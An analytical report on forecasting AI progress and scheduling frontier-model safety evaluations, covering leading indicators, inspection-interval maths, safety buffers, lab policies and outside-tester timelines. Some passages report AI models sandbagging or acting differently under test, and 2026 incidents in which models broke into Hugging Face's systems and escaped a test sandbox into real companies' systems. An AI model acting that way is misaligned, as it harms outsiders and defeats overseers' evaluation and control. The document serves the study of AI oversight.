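Most forecasters start with published measurements. Investment and computing power change earliest. The largest technology companies have been investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, which suggests they believe their own forecasts. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the biggest investors also make some of the boldest predictions, so the spending is not independent confirmation of those predictions. A company may also spend mainly because it fears falling behind a rival. Computing power is easier to observe than ability but doesn't determine it. A rule that applies above a fixed amount of computing power also encourages developers to stay just below that amount.

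Benchmark scores take little effort to collect and come out often, but test questions can leak into training data, and a model can score well by exploiting patterns that have little to do with the skill being tested. Time horizons are closer to real work but take far more effort to measure. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes Nathan Witkin, a research writer at NYU Stern, who thinks METR's errors make it impossible to draw meaningful conclusions from its benchmark. That seems too strong. Cotra's January forecast relied on METR's trend and underestimated progress, because models improved faster than the trend implied, so even a crude reading of the trend gave some warning.

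Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant indicator of rapid gains to come. It can move early, because research speeds up before it produces better models. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has begun to use it too. Its forecasters try to predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two ways of estimating this date, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI revenue. It is hard to say what time horizon a model would need to reach that point, but much easier to say how large the speed-up would have to be. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found mildly reassuring.

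Developers can measure automation inside their own companies, but competition gives them reasons to keep the results private, so outsiders have to infer it from indirect signs. METR's investigation at Anthropic shows that an outside group can get a closer look, though it took 11 weeks and required the company's cooperation.

Real incidents may persuade sceptics whom no benchmark would convince, but such incidents are rare, may come too late to prevent harm, and can be misleading. In January 2026, a social network with more than a million AI agents attracted enormous attention. Security researchers then found that people had directed much of the activity, so anyone who had updated on the first reports would have had to reverse most of that update.

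Expert surveys collect knowledge that may not appear in public data, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines outperforming people at every task. Experts can also disagree widely about a concrete event. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

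Crowd forecasts react faster than surveys. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to around 2033 in early 2026. But forecasters look at the same benchmarks and time horizons as everyone else, so a team that counts both the benchmarks and the forecast is partly counting the same evidence twice.

### Newman's signs of a fast timeline

*Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, January 2025) described the slowest and fastest futures that seemed defensible and listed signs that would distinguish them. Newman defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In the fast future, Newman expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. The table lists the main signs.

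| Sign of the fast future | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sustained progress in reasoning | observed in mathematics and programming |
| Similar progress on messy tasks without clear right answers | mixed |
| AI agents in wide use | observed in programming, less clear elsewhere |
| AI completing much longer tasks | observed for software that is easy to check |
| A larger model that improves across the board | observed in April 2026, a little late |
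| Rapidly growing spending on data centres | observed |
| A breakthrough as important as reasoning models every year | not clearly observed |

Opinion about agents changed especially quickly. Rob Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, considers it plausible that AI can complete software projects that would take people up to several years, if the results are easy to check. Redwood thinks the projects would have to be much shorter for AI to succeed 90% of the time.

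The evidence on messy work is weaker. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists soaring AI revenue and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI among the year's main developments, but notes that AI still struggles to run a business. Newman expected the fast future to need breakthroughs in methods that let models keep learning on the job. Much of this year's progress seems to have come instead from larger training runs and AI's help with research.

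More of the signs point to the fast future than to the slow one, but they don't deserve equal weight. Newman's slow future also included increasingly impressive results in mathematics and programming, with AI remaining weak at everything hard to check. This year's most prominent successes are therefore fairly weak evidence for the fast future over the slow one. Progress on messy tasks would be much stronger evidence, but results on those tasks are still mixed.

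Newman thought the most important question was how much AI was accelerating AI research, but left it off the list because outsiders might not be able to see the answer. METR's November assessment made the answer partly visible. In the slow future, AI made researchers only about twice as fast. Anthropic's staff now estimate a speed-up of around 12 times. Even if that is three times too high, the real speed-up would be around four times, still well above the slow future's figure. This probably matters more than any row in the table.

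The list would have been more useful with thresholds, because two people can disagree for years about whether a model "consistently wows people". *AI 2027* described dated events, so its creators could later compare them with what happened. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports their estimate that events were unfolding at about 70 to 90% of the predicted pace.

### When an indicator stops working

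The main objection to leading indicators is that they can stop predicting the outcome. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. If investors and regulators watch a benchmark, developers will train their models to do well on it. New technology can also make an indicator unreliable even if nobody targets it, as reasoning models did for people who judged progress by the gains from larger pretraining runs.

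Training for a test makes a high score weaker evidence. Suppose a benchmark score has a 60% chance of appearing in the fast future and a 15% chance in the slow one. Seeing it would move a forecaster's belief in the fast future from 50% to 80%. If there is also a 30% chance that developers have trained for the test so thoroughly that the score appears in either future, its probability rises to 72% in the fast future and 40.5% in the slow one, and seeing it moves the forecaster only to 64%. If the score doesn't appear, belief in the fast future falls to 32% with or without this distortion, because the distortion can only create high scores.

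On tests for dangerous abilities, by contrast, companies usually benefit from low scores, which let them release models sooner. A model that refuses to answer or behaves differently during tests will also score low. A high score therefore deserves nearly full weight, and a low score deserves less.

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signs rather than looking for a perfect one. In the example, seeing two signs that developers might distort independently would bring the forecaster's estimate to 76%, almost as high as seeing one sign that nobody could distort. This only works if the signs have different weaknesses. Scores on three mathematics and programming benchmarks may all rise because models have become good at work that computers can check, so a fourth such benchmark would add very little information. A measure of messier work would add more, even if it were noisier.

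Testers can also make results harder to distort. Sarma and colleagues suggest writing new questions every month, generating them during the test, or keeping them secret under strict controls, with funding that doesn't depend on the developers. Each test then takes more resources, so a team may prefer to protect one or two important tests and accept some distortion in the rest.

Some indicators become less useful over time even if nobody distorts them. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicts that time horizons will no longer be very informative once models can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. A team that relies on time horizons should start measuring a replacement now, while both measures still work, so it can check whether they move together.

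## How often to evaluate: intervals, triggers and safety margins

Leading indicators can warn a team that a model may be close to a capability threshold, but the team still has to run an evaluation to find out whether the model has crossed it. If the team tests only twice a year, it may not discover a crossing for six months. Weekly testing will reveal a crossing sooner but leave the team no time to improve its tests.

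Engineers have the same problem with standby generators, fire alarms and other equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. The mathematics they use to decide how often to inspect it applies to AI evaluation with little change.

### The square-root rule

In 1963 Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan published a method for choosing inspection dates when each inspection costs money and so does the time between a failure and its discovery. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a failure is a model crossing a capability threshold. Let *c* be the cost of an evaluation, *h* the hazard rate (the chance of a crossing per month), and *L* the loss for each month that a crossing goes undetected.

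If the team tests every *T* months, it spends *c*/*T* a month on testing. The chance of a crossing in any one interval is about *hT*. The crossing is about equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so on average it goes undetected for *T*/2 months and costs *LT*/2. Multiplying this by *hT* and dividing by the length of the interval gives an expected loss of *hLT*/2 a month. The total monthly cost is therefore

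*c*/*T* + *hLT*/2

The derivative with respect to *T* is −*c*/*T*² + *hL*/2. Setting it to zero gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*hL*))

This is an approximation that works as long as a crossing within any single interval is unlikely.

Suppose an evaluation costs 2 units, the hazard is 2% a month, and each undetected month causes a loss of 8 units. The best interval is √(4/0.16), or five months. If the hazard rises fourfold to 8%, the best interval halves to two and a half months. Four times the risk therefore requires only twice as many tests, though many people would probably guess four times as many.

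Nobody knows the hazard or the loss precisely, but a rough forecast is good enough for setting the interval because moderate errors add little to the total cost. At the best interval in the example, five months, testing costs 0.4 a month and undetected crossings cost another 0.4. Testing every six months instead raises the total by less than 2%. Testing twice or half as often as is best raises it by 25%, but the team would have to misjudge the hazard by a factor of four to be that far off.

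### When the hazard changes

In 1974 the mathematician Joseph Keller showed that a team can use nearly the same rule when the hazard changes over time, as long as it uses the hazard at each date. With the costs above, the team would test every ten months while the hazard is 0.5% a month, every five months at 2%, and every two and a half months at 8%.

This gives some support to the idea that developers should test more often as training compute rises. Suppose a team is certain the threshold lies within the next five doublings of compute, and considers each doubling equally likely. The chance of crossing it during the next doubling is 20% at first. After three doublings without a crossing, only two remain, so the chance is 50%. If the doublings come at a steady pace, the team should by then be testing about 1.6 times as often as at the start.

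The result changes if the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the threshold lies far beyond those five doublings. The chance of a crossing in the next doubling then starts at 10% and rises to only 14% after three doublings without a crossing. Once all five have passed without one, the team should test less often than it did at the start, even though models use 32 times as much compute. The team should therefore base its testing frequency on how close it thinks the threshold is and how fast models are approaching it, rather than on the absolute size of a training run.

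### Tests that miss

All of this assumes that a test never misses. If each test detects a crossing with probability *s*, whatever the earlier tests found, the team will miss it (1 − *s*)/*s* times on average before detecting it. Each miss adds another interval, so the mean delay is

*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *s*)/*s* = *T*(1/*s* − 1/2)

A team that tests every six months with a sensitivity of 0.9 detects a crossing after a mean delay of 3.7 months. A team that tests every three months with a sensitivity of 0.5 has a mean delay of 4.5 months, although it runs twice as many tests. The second team is also more likely to leave a crossing undetected for over six months, with a 25% chance compared with 10% for the first.

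Weak tests can still be worthwhile if they are cheap. When the team runs each test at its own best interval, the total cost is proportional to the square root of *c*(1/*s* − 1/2), where *c* is the cost of running the test once and *s* is its sensitivity. A test with a sensitivity of 0.5 therefore gives a lower total cost than one with a sensitivity of 0.9 if each run costs less than about 41% as much.

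That comparison assumes that misses are independent, and they often won't be. If a quick test misses an ability because of poor elicitation, it will probably miss it again next month for the same reason. Suppose half of all dangerous abilities never show up in the quick test. Running it every day would still miss that half. If a team runs the quick test monthly and the thorough one every six months, it will find the abilities the quick test can detect after about two weeks on average and the rest after 3.7 months, for an overall mean delay of about 2.1 months.

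Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time, running it monthly produces 1.2 false alarms a year on average, compared with 0.2 if it is run twice a year. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) also warns that evaluations developers run often can become targets, which makes them less reliable as measures (Goodhart's law). A team can reduce this risk by reserving some tasks for the thorough test.

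### How large a safety buffer has to be

Because safeguards can take months to build, developers try to raise the alarm before a model reaches the threshold for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual method. A developer can't run evaluations constantly, so it chooses a safety buffer, either a multiple of effective compute or a number of months. It then looks for test results that would indicate a model is still that far below the threshold. A model that reaches those results sets off the alarm.

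To see how large the buffer has to be, imagine a model that falls just short of the alarm level on the day of a test. The team won't test again until the next interval has passed. It then needs time to run the test and study the results, and the company needs time to prepare its safeguards. So

buffer ≥ interval + time to test + time to prepare safeguards

If the team tests every six months, each test takes one month, and safeguards take six months to prepare, the buffer has to be 13 months. Testing every three months would reduce it to ten. Preparing half of the safeguards in advance would also reduce it to ten, without adding any tests.

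To express the buffer in effective compute, the team needs to know how fast effective compute is growing. If it grows by a factor of *G* a year, an *x*-fold rise takes 12 × ln *x* / ln *G* months. The table uses the twelvefold annual growth that 80,000 Hours estimates, along with a slower and a faster case. In the slower case, computing power grows by 56% a year and algorithms still improve threefold. In the faster case, each year brings two years' progress at the twelvefold rate, so effective compute grows 144-fold a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a doubled rate of progress in the same way, with 9-fold growth becoming 81-fold.

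| Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a 4x rise | Time for a 6x rise | What a 6x buffer leaves after a 4x interval | Buffer needed with a 4x interval, one month of testing and six months of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7x | 10.8 months | 13.9 months | 3.2 months | 10x |
| 12x | 6.7 months | 8.7 months | 2.0 months | 17x |
| 144x | 3.3 months | 4.3 months | 1.0 month | 73x |

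The fourth column matters because Anthropic's original policy combined a 6x buffer with tests at every 4x rise in effective compute. At twelvefold growth, this left two months to finish a test and prepare safeguards, which might have been enough if the safeguards were nearly ready, but not if the company had to start from nothing. The last column shows that a buffer expressed in effective compute can become far too small when progress speeds up, because the company still needs the same number of months to prepare, but the models advance twice as far in that time.

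These figures assume smooth growth. But a developer may train a model with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor. A 6x buffer then gives no warning unless the team tests the model partway through training.

A buffer works only if weaker skills that the team can measure appear before the dangerous ones, an assumption that *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls unjustifiable. The gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or a dangerous ability may appear without the expected precursors. Better algorithms or improvements after training can also close the gap without more training compute.

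In its paper, Google DeepMind recommends tests that show gradual progress, such as milestones within a long task, over tests with a single pass mark. Tests of this kind should at least help a team notice when the gap is closing faster than it expected. But if an ability has no precursors, even very frequent tests will give no warning, and only safeguards the company has already prepared will protect it.

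### Anthropic's schedule from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has explained its testing schedule, and its reasons for changing it, in unusual detail. The first version of its policy, in September 2023, called for evaluations at every 4x rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It also included the 6x buffer and a suggested amount of compute for elicitation.

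A year later, Anthropic checked how well it had followed these rules and described the results on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late because teams wanted more time to improve their elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish a 6x buffer. The company admitted that its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need proper predictions later.

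The second version, in October 2024, kept the 4x step but extended the three-month interval to six months of accumulated improvements after training. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over comprehensive ones and over work on better methods. The second version also replaced the fixed 6x buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's results.

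By the delay formula, doubling the interval doubles the mean delay unless sensitivity improves. If each rushed test had a 50% chance of catching a crossing, each slower test would need an 80% chance to keep the mean delay the same. If the rushed tests' chance was already above two thirds, no improvement could make up for the longer interval. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, and if it was right, the change probably lengthened the average delay. The change may still have been sensible, because the company ran fewer tests, staff had time to build better ones, and a few months' delay probably mattered less in 2024, when models were further from the thresholds.

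In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and introduced Risk Reports, which assess all of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic has to publish one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report describes the company's models as they stood on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis in two cases:

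- when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public;
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has analysed in public.

These timing rules don't include effective compute. They depend much more on Anthropic's judgement, because the 30-day period begins when the company makes a determination, not when a model crosses a threshold. Such determinations are getting harder. In February, when Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, it said confidently ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

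### How quickly reports go out of date

The first Risk Report was soon out of date. By 8 May, when METR (2026) published its review of the report's section on automated research, Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The report and the review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither applied to Mythos Preview. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

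The second Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

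If they had, the public learned of it at least 113 days late. At twelvefold annual growth, effective compute more than doubles in that time. At twice the pace it rises 4.7-fold, which is more than the growth Anthropic's earlier policies allowed between tests. Much of the delay came from the length of the investigation, not the reporting schedule. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that on the day the review came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a company report in the coming weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

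Reviews can be faster when their scope is narrower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 within about a month. Anthropic's current policy asks outside reviewers of Risk Reports to comment within 30 days of receiving them. If the company waits for the review before acting, that month counts as part of the time needed for testing in the buffer calculation.

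METR's review of another part of the August report raises the question of whether such reports, even if published on time, would detect a growing danger. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted parts of the review, but did neither.

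Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

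If a model is judged safe mainly because of what it can't do, that judgment needs checking again as soon as the model can do more. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities could change suddenly with scale. More frequent reports would help with sudden changes only if the tests behind them were sensitive enough to detect them.

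### Rules that a company can rewrite

Critics of the 2026 policy object mainly to its flexibility. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Because Anthropic can change the contents at any time, outsiders ultimately have to trust the company. Mowshowitz still counts the regular Risk Reports among the most important parts of the policy.

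The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for dropping its earlier promise to slow down or stop if it could not give adequate assurances about risk. He also objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which supplements the policy, has no binding rules on internal deployments. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes Calvin's overall picture of the company. Mowshowitz reads Amodei as defending both changes as necessary for flexibility.

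The history of the schedule gives each side some support. In 2024 a fixed deadline was pushing teams into hurried work, and a company that could never change its methods would be stuck with outdated tests. But Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026, and two of the revisions changed how it defines the threshold for automated research. Under the July definition, the threshold isn't crossed if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors hold the overall rate of progress steady. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. That may be a fair definition of the danger, but frequent redefinition makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a model crossed the threshold.

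A company could keep most of the flexibility by setting only a maximum gap between evaluations and leaving the choice of tests open. Anthropic does this for its reports, with a maximum gap of six months, but sets no comparable maximum for evaluations of individual models between reports.

### What other developers and the EU require

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also moved away from fixed steps in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for one at every sixfold increase. If effective compute had grown twelvefold a year and been the only trigger, OpenAI would have tested about every 3.3 months, Anthropic every 6.7 and Google DeepMind every 8.7.

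The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. It also requires lighter evaluations at trigger points that each company defines. The triggers can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute the model uses when answering, or which tools it can operate.

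| Framework | Fixed rise in effective compute | Regular dates | Other main triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | every three months | none |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4x | six months of improvements after training | none |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | none | a report every three to six months | a much more capable public model, or a riskier internal one |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2x | none | a major algorithmic breakthrough |
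| OpenAI, 2025 | none | none | external release, a large advance in ability, new conditions of use |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x | three months of fine-tuning progress | none |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | none | none | first external release, a material rise in ability |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | the company decides | a report update at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions | market release, and any trigger points the company defines |

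*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's 2025 rules 10% for evaluation frequency. The company says it may test more often if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate, but it doesn't specify how large the buffer is or what determines the frequency, so outsiders can't check whether it is following its own rule. The EU Code has a similar weakness, since it requires companies to have trigger points but lets them choose how far apart these are.

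When the companies dropped the compute steps, they also lost a way to shorten the interval automatically when progress speeds up. Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, with twelvefold growth a year, the six-month limit would have come before the 4x step. If progress then doubled in speed, the 4x step would have come first and shortened the interval to 3.3 months. Under the 2026 rule, Anthropic may publish a Risk Report every three months when progress is fast, but it can also keep to six.

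### Choosing what starts an evaluation

The simplest trigger is a fixed date, and outsiders can easily see whether a company has met it. Testing on fixed dates also catches improvements that need no extra training compute. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single window, from 16 February to 16 March. A shared window makes it easier to compare companies, and it includes models that no company was planning to release. But a model finished the day after the window closes has to wait for the next one, however capable it is.

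Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so a compute trigger gives testers time to prepare. Its main weakness is that effective compute includes an estimate of algorithmic progress. If a developer underestimates effective compute by a factor of two, it will test after an 8x rise when it meant to test after 4x. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that lengthens the interval between tests from 6.7 months to ten. Work after the main training run can also add a great deal of ability, as it has in reasoning models, and this work is hard to convert into effective compute.

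A jump in benchmark scores is a good reason for an extra evaluation, but a team shouldn't wait for one before it tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that by the time anyone notices a jump in a model's abilities, it may already be larger than the safeguards can handle. The usual warning signs are also general benchmarks, which may barely move while a particular dangerous skill improves.

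A planned release is a useful trigger for evaluation because the company can still hold the model back. But models can do harm before their release, as METR argued in a January 2025 post listed in its *Updates*. According to Amodei's reply to Calvin, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available only in June, after strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks. A company that tested only before general release could have used such a model internally for four months without evaluating it. When minor releases are frequent, testing each one uses up testers' time on models that have hardly changed.

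Since each trigger fails in different circumstances, a company should probably test at whichever comes first. A reasonable rule might require a thorough evaluation every six months, at every 4x rise in effective compute, and before a much stronger model goes into wide use inside or outside the company. An unexpected jump on a cheap benchmark would also trigger an evaluation. During a period of steady growth, this rule would cost little more than testing every six months.

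If models approach a threshold twice as fast, the compute step halves the interval between evaluations. The faster approach doubles the hazard and also makes each month of delay more harmful, because the undetected model's successors become more dangerous sooner. If the monthly loss doubles too, the square-root rule also halves the best interval. The rule would shorten it by only about 30% if the hazard alone doubled, which is why the compute step may look like an overreaction.

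How often effective compute now reaches the 4x step is uncertain. Mowshowitz quotes METR's overall estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If growth in effective compute has sped up by the same factor, a 4x rise takes between 2.2 and 5.1 months.

At the short end of that range, a thorough evaluation would hardly be finished before the next one was due. METR's investigation at Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, and at three times the old pace, effective compute would have risen nearly fivefold in that time. A team in that position can't solve the problem by testing more often, but it could build on work that is already under way. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by promising six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according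 to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Evaluators who follow a company's models continuously wouldn't need to spend the first weeks of each assessment learning how its systems work. If that still isn't fast enough, the company has to prepare stronger safeguards before test results show they are needed, or wait longer before training the next model.

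## At which stage of a model's life to test

The event that triggers an evaluation also determines how finished the model is when testers get it. A forecast made before training comes while every decision is still open, but it gives only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do. A test just before release measures the model's abilities much better, but by then the company may have been using the model for months.

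| Stage | What testers can learn | Decisions still open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | a rough range for the model's abilities | whether to train it, how large to make it, what data to leave out | forecasters' time |
| During training | sudden jumps on benchmarks, partial success on hard tasks | pausing the run, tightening security | computing power, and extra training to make unfinished models testable |
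| Before internal use | what the model can do with tools | which staff may use it, and for what | delay to the company's own research |
| Before public release | the model's full ability with current techniques | release, limited release, stronger safeguards | expert time and delayed sales |
| After release | real misuse, and abilities that new techniques bring out | restricting access, preparing for the next model | harm that happens in the meantime |

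The best stage depends partly on the danger. The Frontier Model Forum thinks companies can test for misuse by people with few resources fairly close to release, because such people usually need wide access to a model before they become a serious concern. It sees more reason to test early whether a model can act on its own or deceive its testers, and whether it has abilities that would be especially dangerous in the hands of a sophisticated attacker, who might steal the model during training.

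### Before and during training

A company that expects a model to be too dangerous for its safeguards can decide not to train it. Once the weights exist, someone can steal them. The company can reverse a decision to use the model, by withdrawing a public model or telling staff to stop using an internal one. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) therefore describes training as much less reversible than public or internal use.

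Forecasts at this stage are imprecise, but some decisions don't need much precision. The Frontier Model Forum describes teams working out possible threats in advance when a planned model might greatly exceed existing ones, then recommending closer monitoring or changes to the training data. A team can take these steps without knowing whether the model will be two or four times as capable as its predecessor.

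A company can also delay training while it improves its security. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if its safety work was still unsatisfactory. The staff it moved to security and monitoring found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

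During training, testers can examine checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through. Automated benchmarks suit this stage well because a company can run them repeatedly with little staff time. Tasks that give partial credit are especially useful, since a model may complete four of the six steps in an attack long before it completes all six. An unexpectedly low score also deserves attention, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

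Testing during training can miss abilities that a checkpoint has but can't yet show. Before fine-tuning, a model may follow instructions so badly that its benchmark score is a poor guide to what the finished model will do. Testers can fine-tune a copy of each important checkpoint, but that takes computing power and time. The Frontier Model Forum says that testing during training still needs more research. For now, a jump in scores during training is probably stronger evidence that a company should prepare than a flat score is evidence that it doesn't need to.

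### Before use inside the company

Most safety testing has focused on the period before public release. METR compares this to crash-testing cars before sale, which makes sense because the main danger comes when customers start driving them. But a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that its developers didn't intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and still considers tests before release necessary.

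Incidents in 2026 made this argument much less hypothetical. During safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes a separate case in which Claude escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment and accessed the systems of three real companies.

These incidents also complicate the case for early testing, because the tests exposed outsiders to harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad goals would already cause harm during training or internal evaluations. Testers therefore need some idea of a model's hacking ability before they run the tests that measure it, so they can decide how tightly to contain the model. Forecasts made before training and benchmark scores from early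 checkpoints can also help with this decision.

The main drawback of testing at this stage is that the company's researchers have to wait for a better tool. A company whose rivals don't wait may be tempted to let staff use the model while testing continues. Anthropic's 30-day rule for reporting on riskier internal models doesn't prevent this, because it applies to models already in use.

### How long outside testers get

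Outside testers usually receive a model shortly before its public release. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some of them were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model, with capped usage, which can greatly reduce how much testing they get done in that time.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing times published up to April 2026. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked only some of the entries. For OpenAI's o1 models, the list matches METR's own dates. METR received o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and o1-preview on 3 September, and stopped testing both on 9 September. The table shows some of the list's entries and adds METR's later test of Claude Opus 5.5.

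| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
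| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The figures don't show a steady decline. METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024 but had more time with Opus 5.5 two years later. The figures are also hard to compare, because some measure access and others measure working time. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that METR's work took 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. Many companies publish no figure, and their testing periods could be longer or shorter than those reported.

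It is clearer that these testing periods are short for the work involved. The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Only GPT-5's testing period comes close. METR received the model four weeks (20 business days) before release, though it isn't clear that METR's access lasted until then.

Testers may forgo a formal assessment when they have too little time, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first checkpoint 12 days before the release and a second two days later, but the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop. The model's results on long tasks led Cotra to abandon a forecast made seven weeks earlier. The Frontier Model Forum recommends earlier and more thorough testing for large jumps in ability, but the UK institute had less time to test this model than the previous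 Opus model.

Better tests can also be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder cybersecurity test with serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million for the flaws alone. Once testers have used a flaw, the software's maker may fix it or a model may learn about it, and the testers will need a new one.

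Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says outside testers get short periods and limited access because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A tester who insists on 20 business days may get no access at all. Outside testers therefore have reason to prepare as much as possible before the model arrives, including the tasks, the software and the rules for interpreting results.

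### What only becomes visible after release

After release, outsiders can usually test a model for as long as they like. They can also improve on the original elicitation, so a low score from before release may become outdated even if the company never changes the model.

METR's repeated measurements show roughly how far an estimate can move. Its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% when it used the revised tasks five months after the model's release, and its estimate for o3 differed by about 20% between software frameworks. Neither result shows that a model gained new abilities after release, but both suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on a safety margin of only 20% above a model's measured score.

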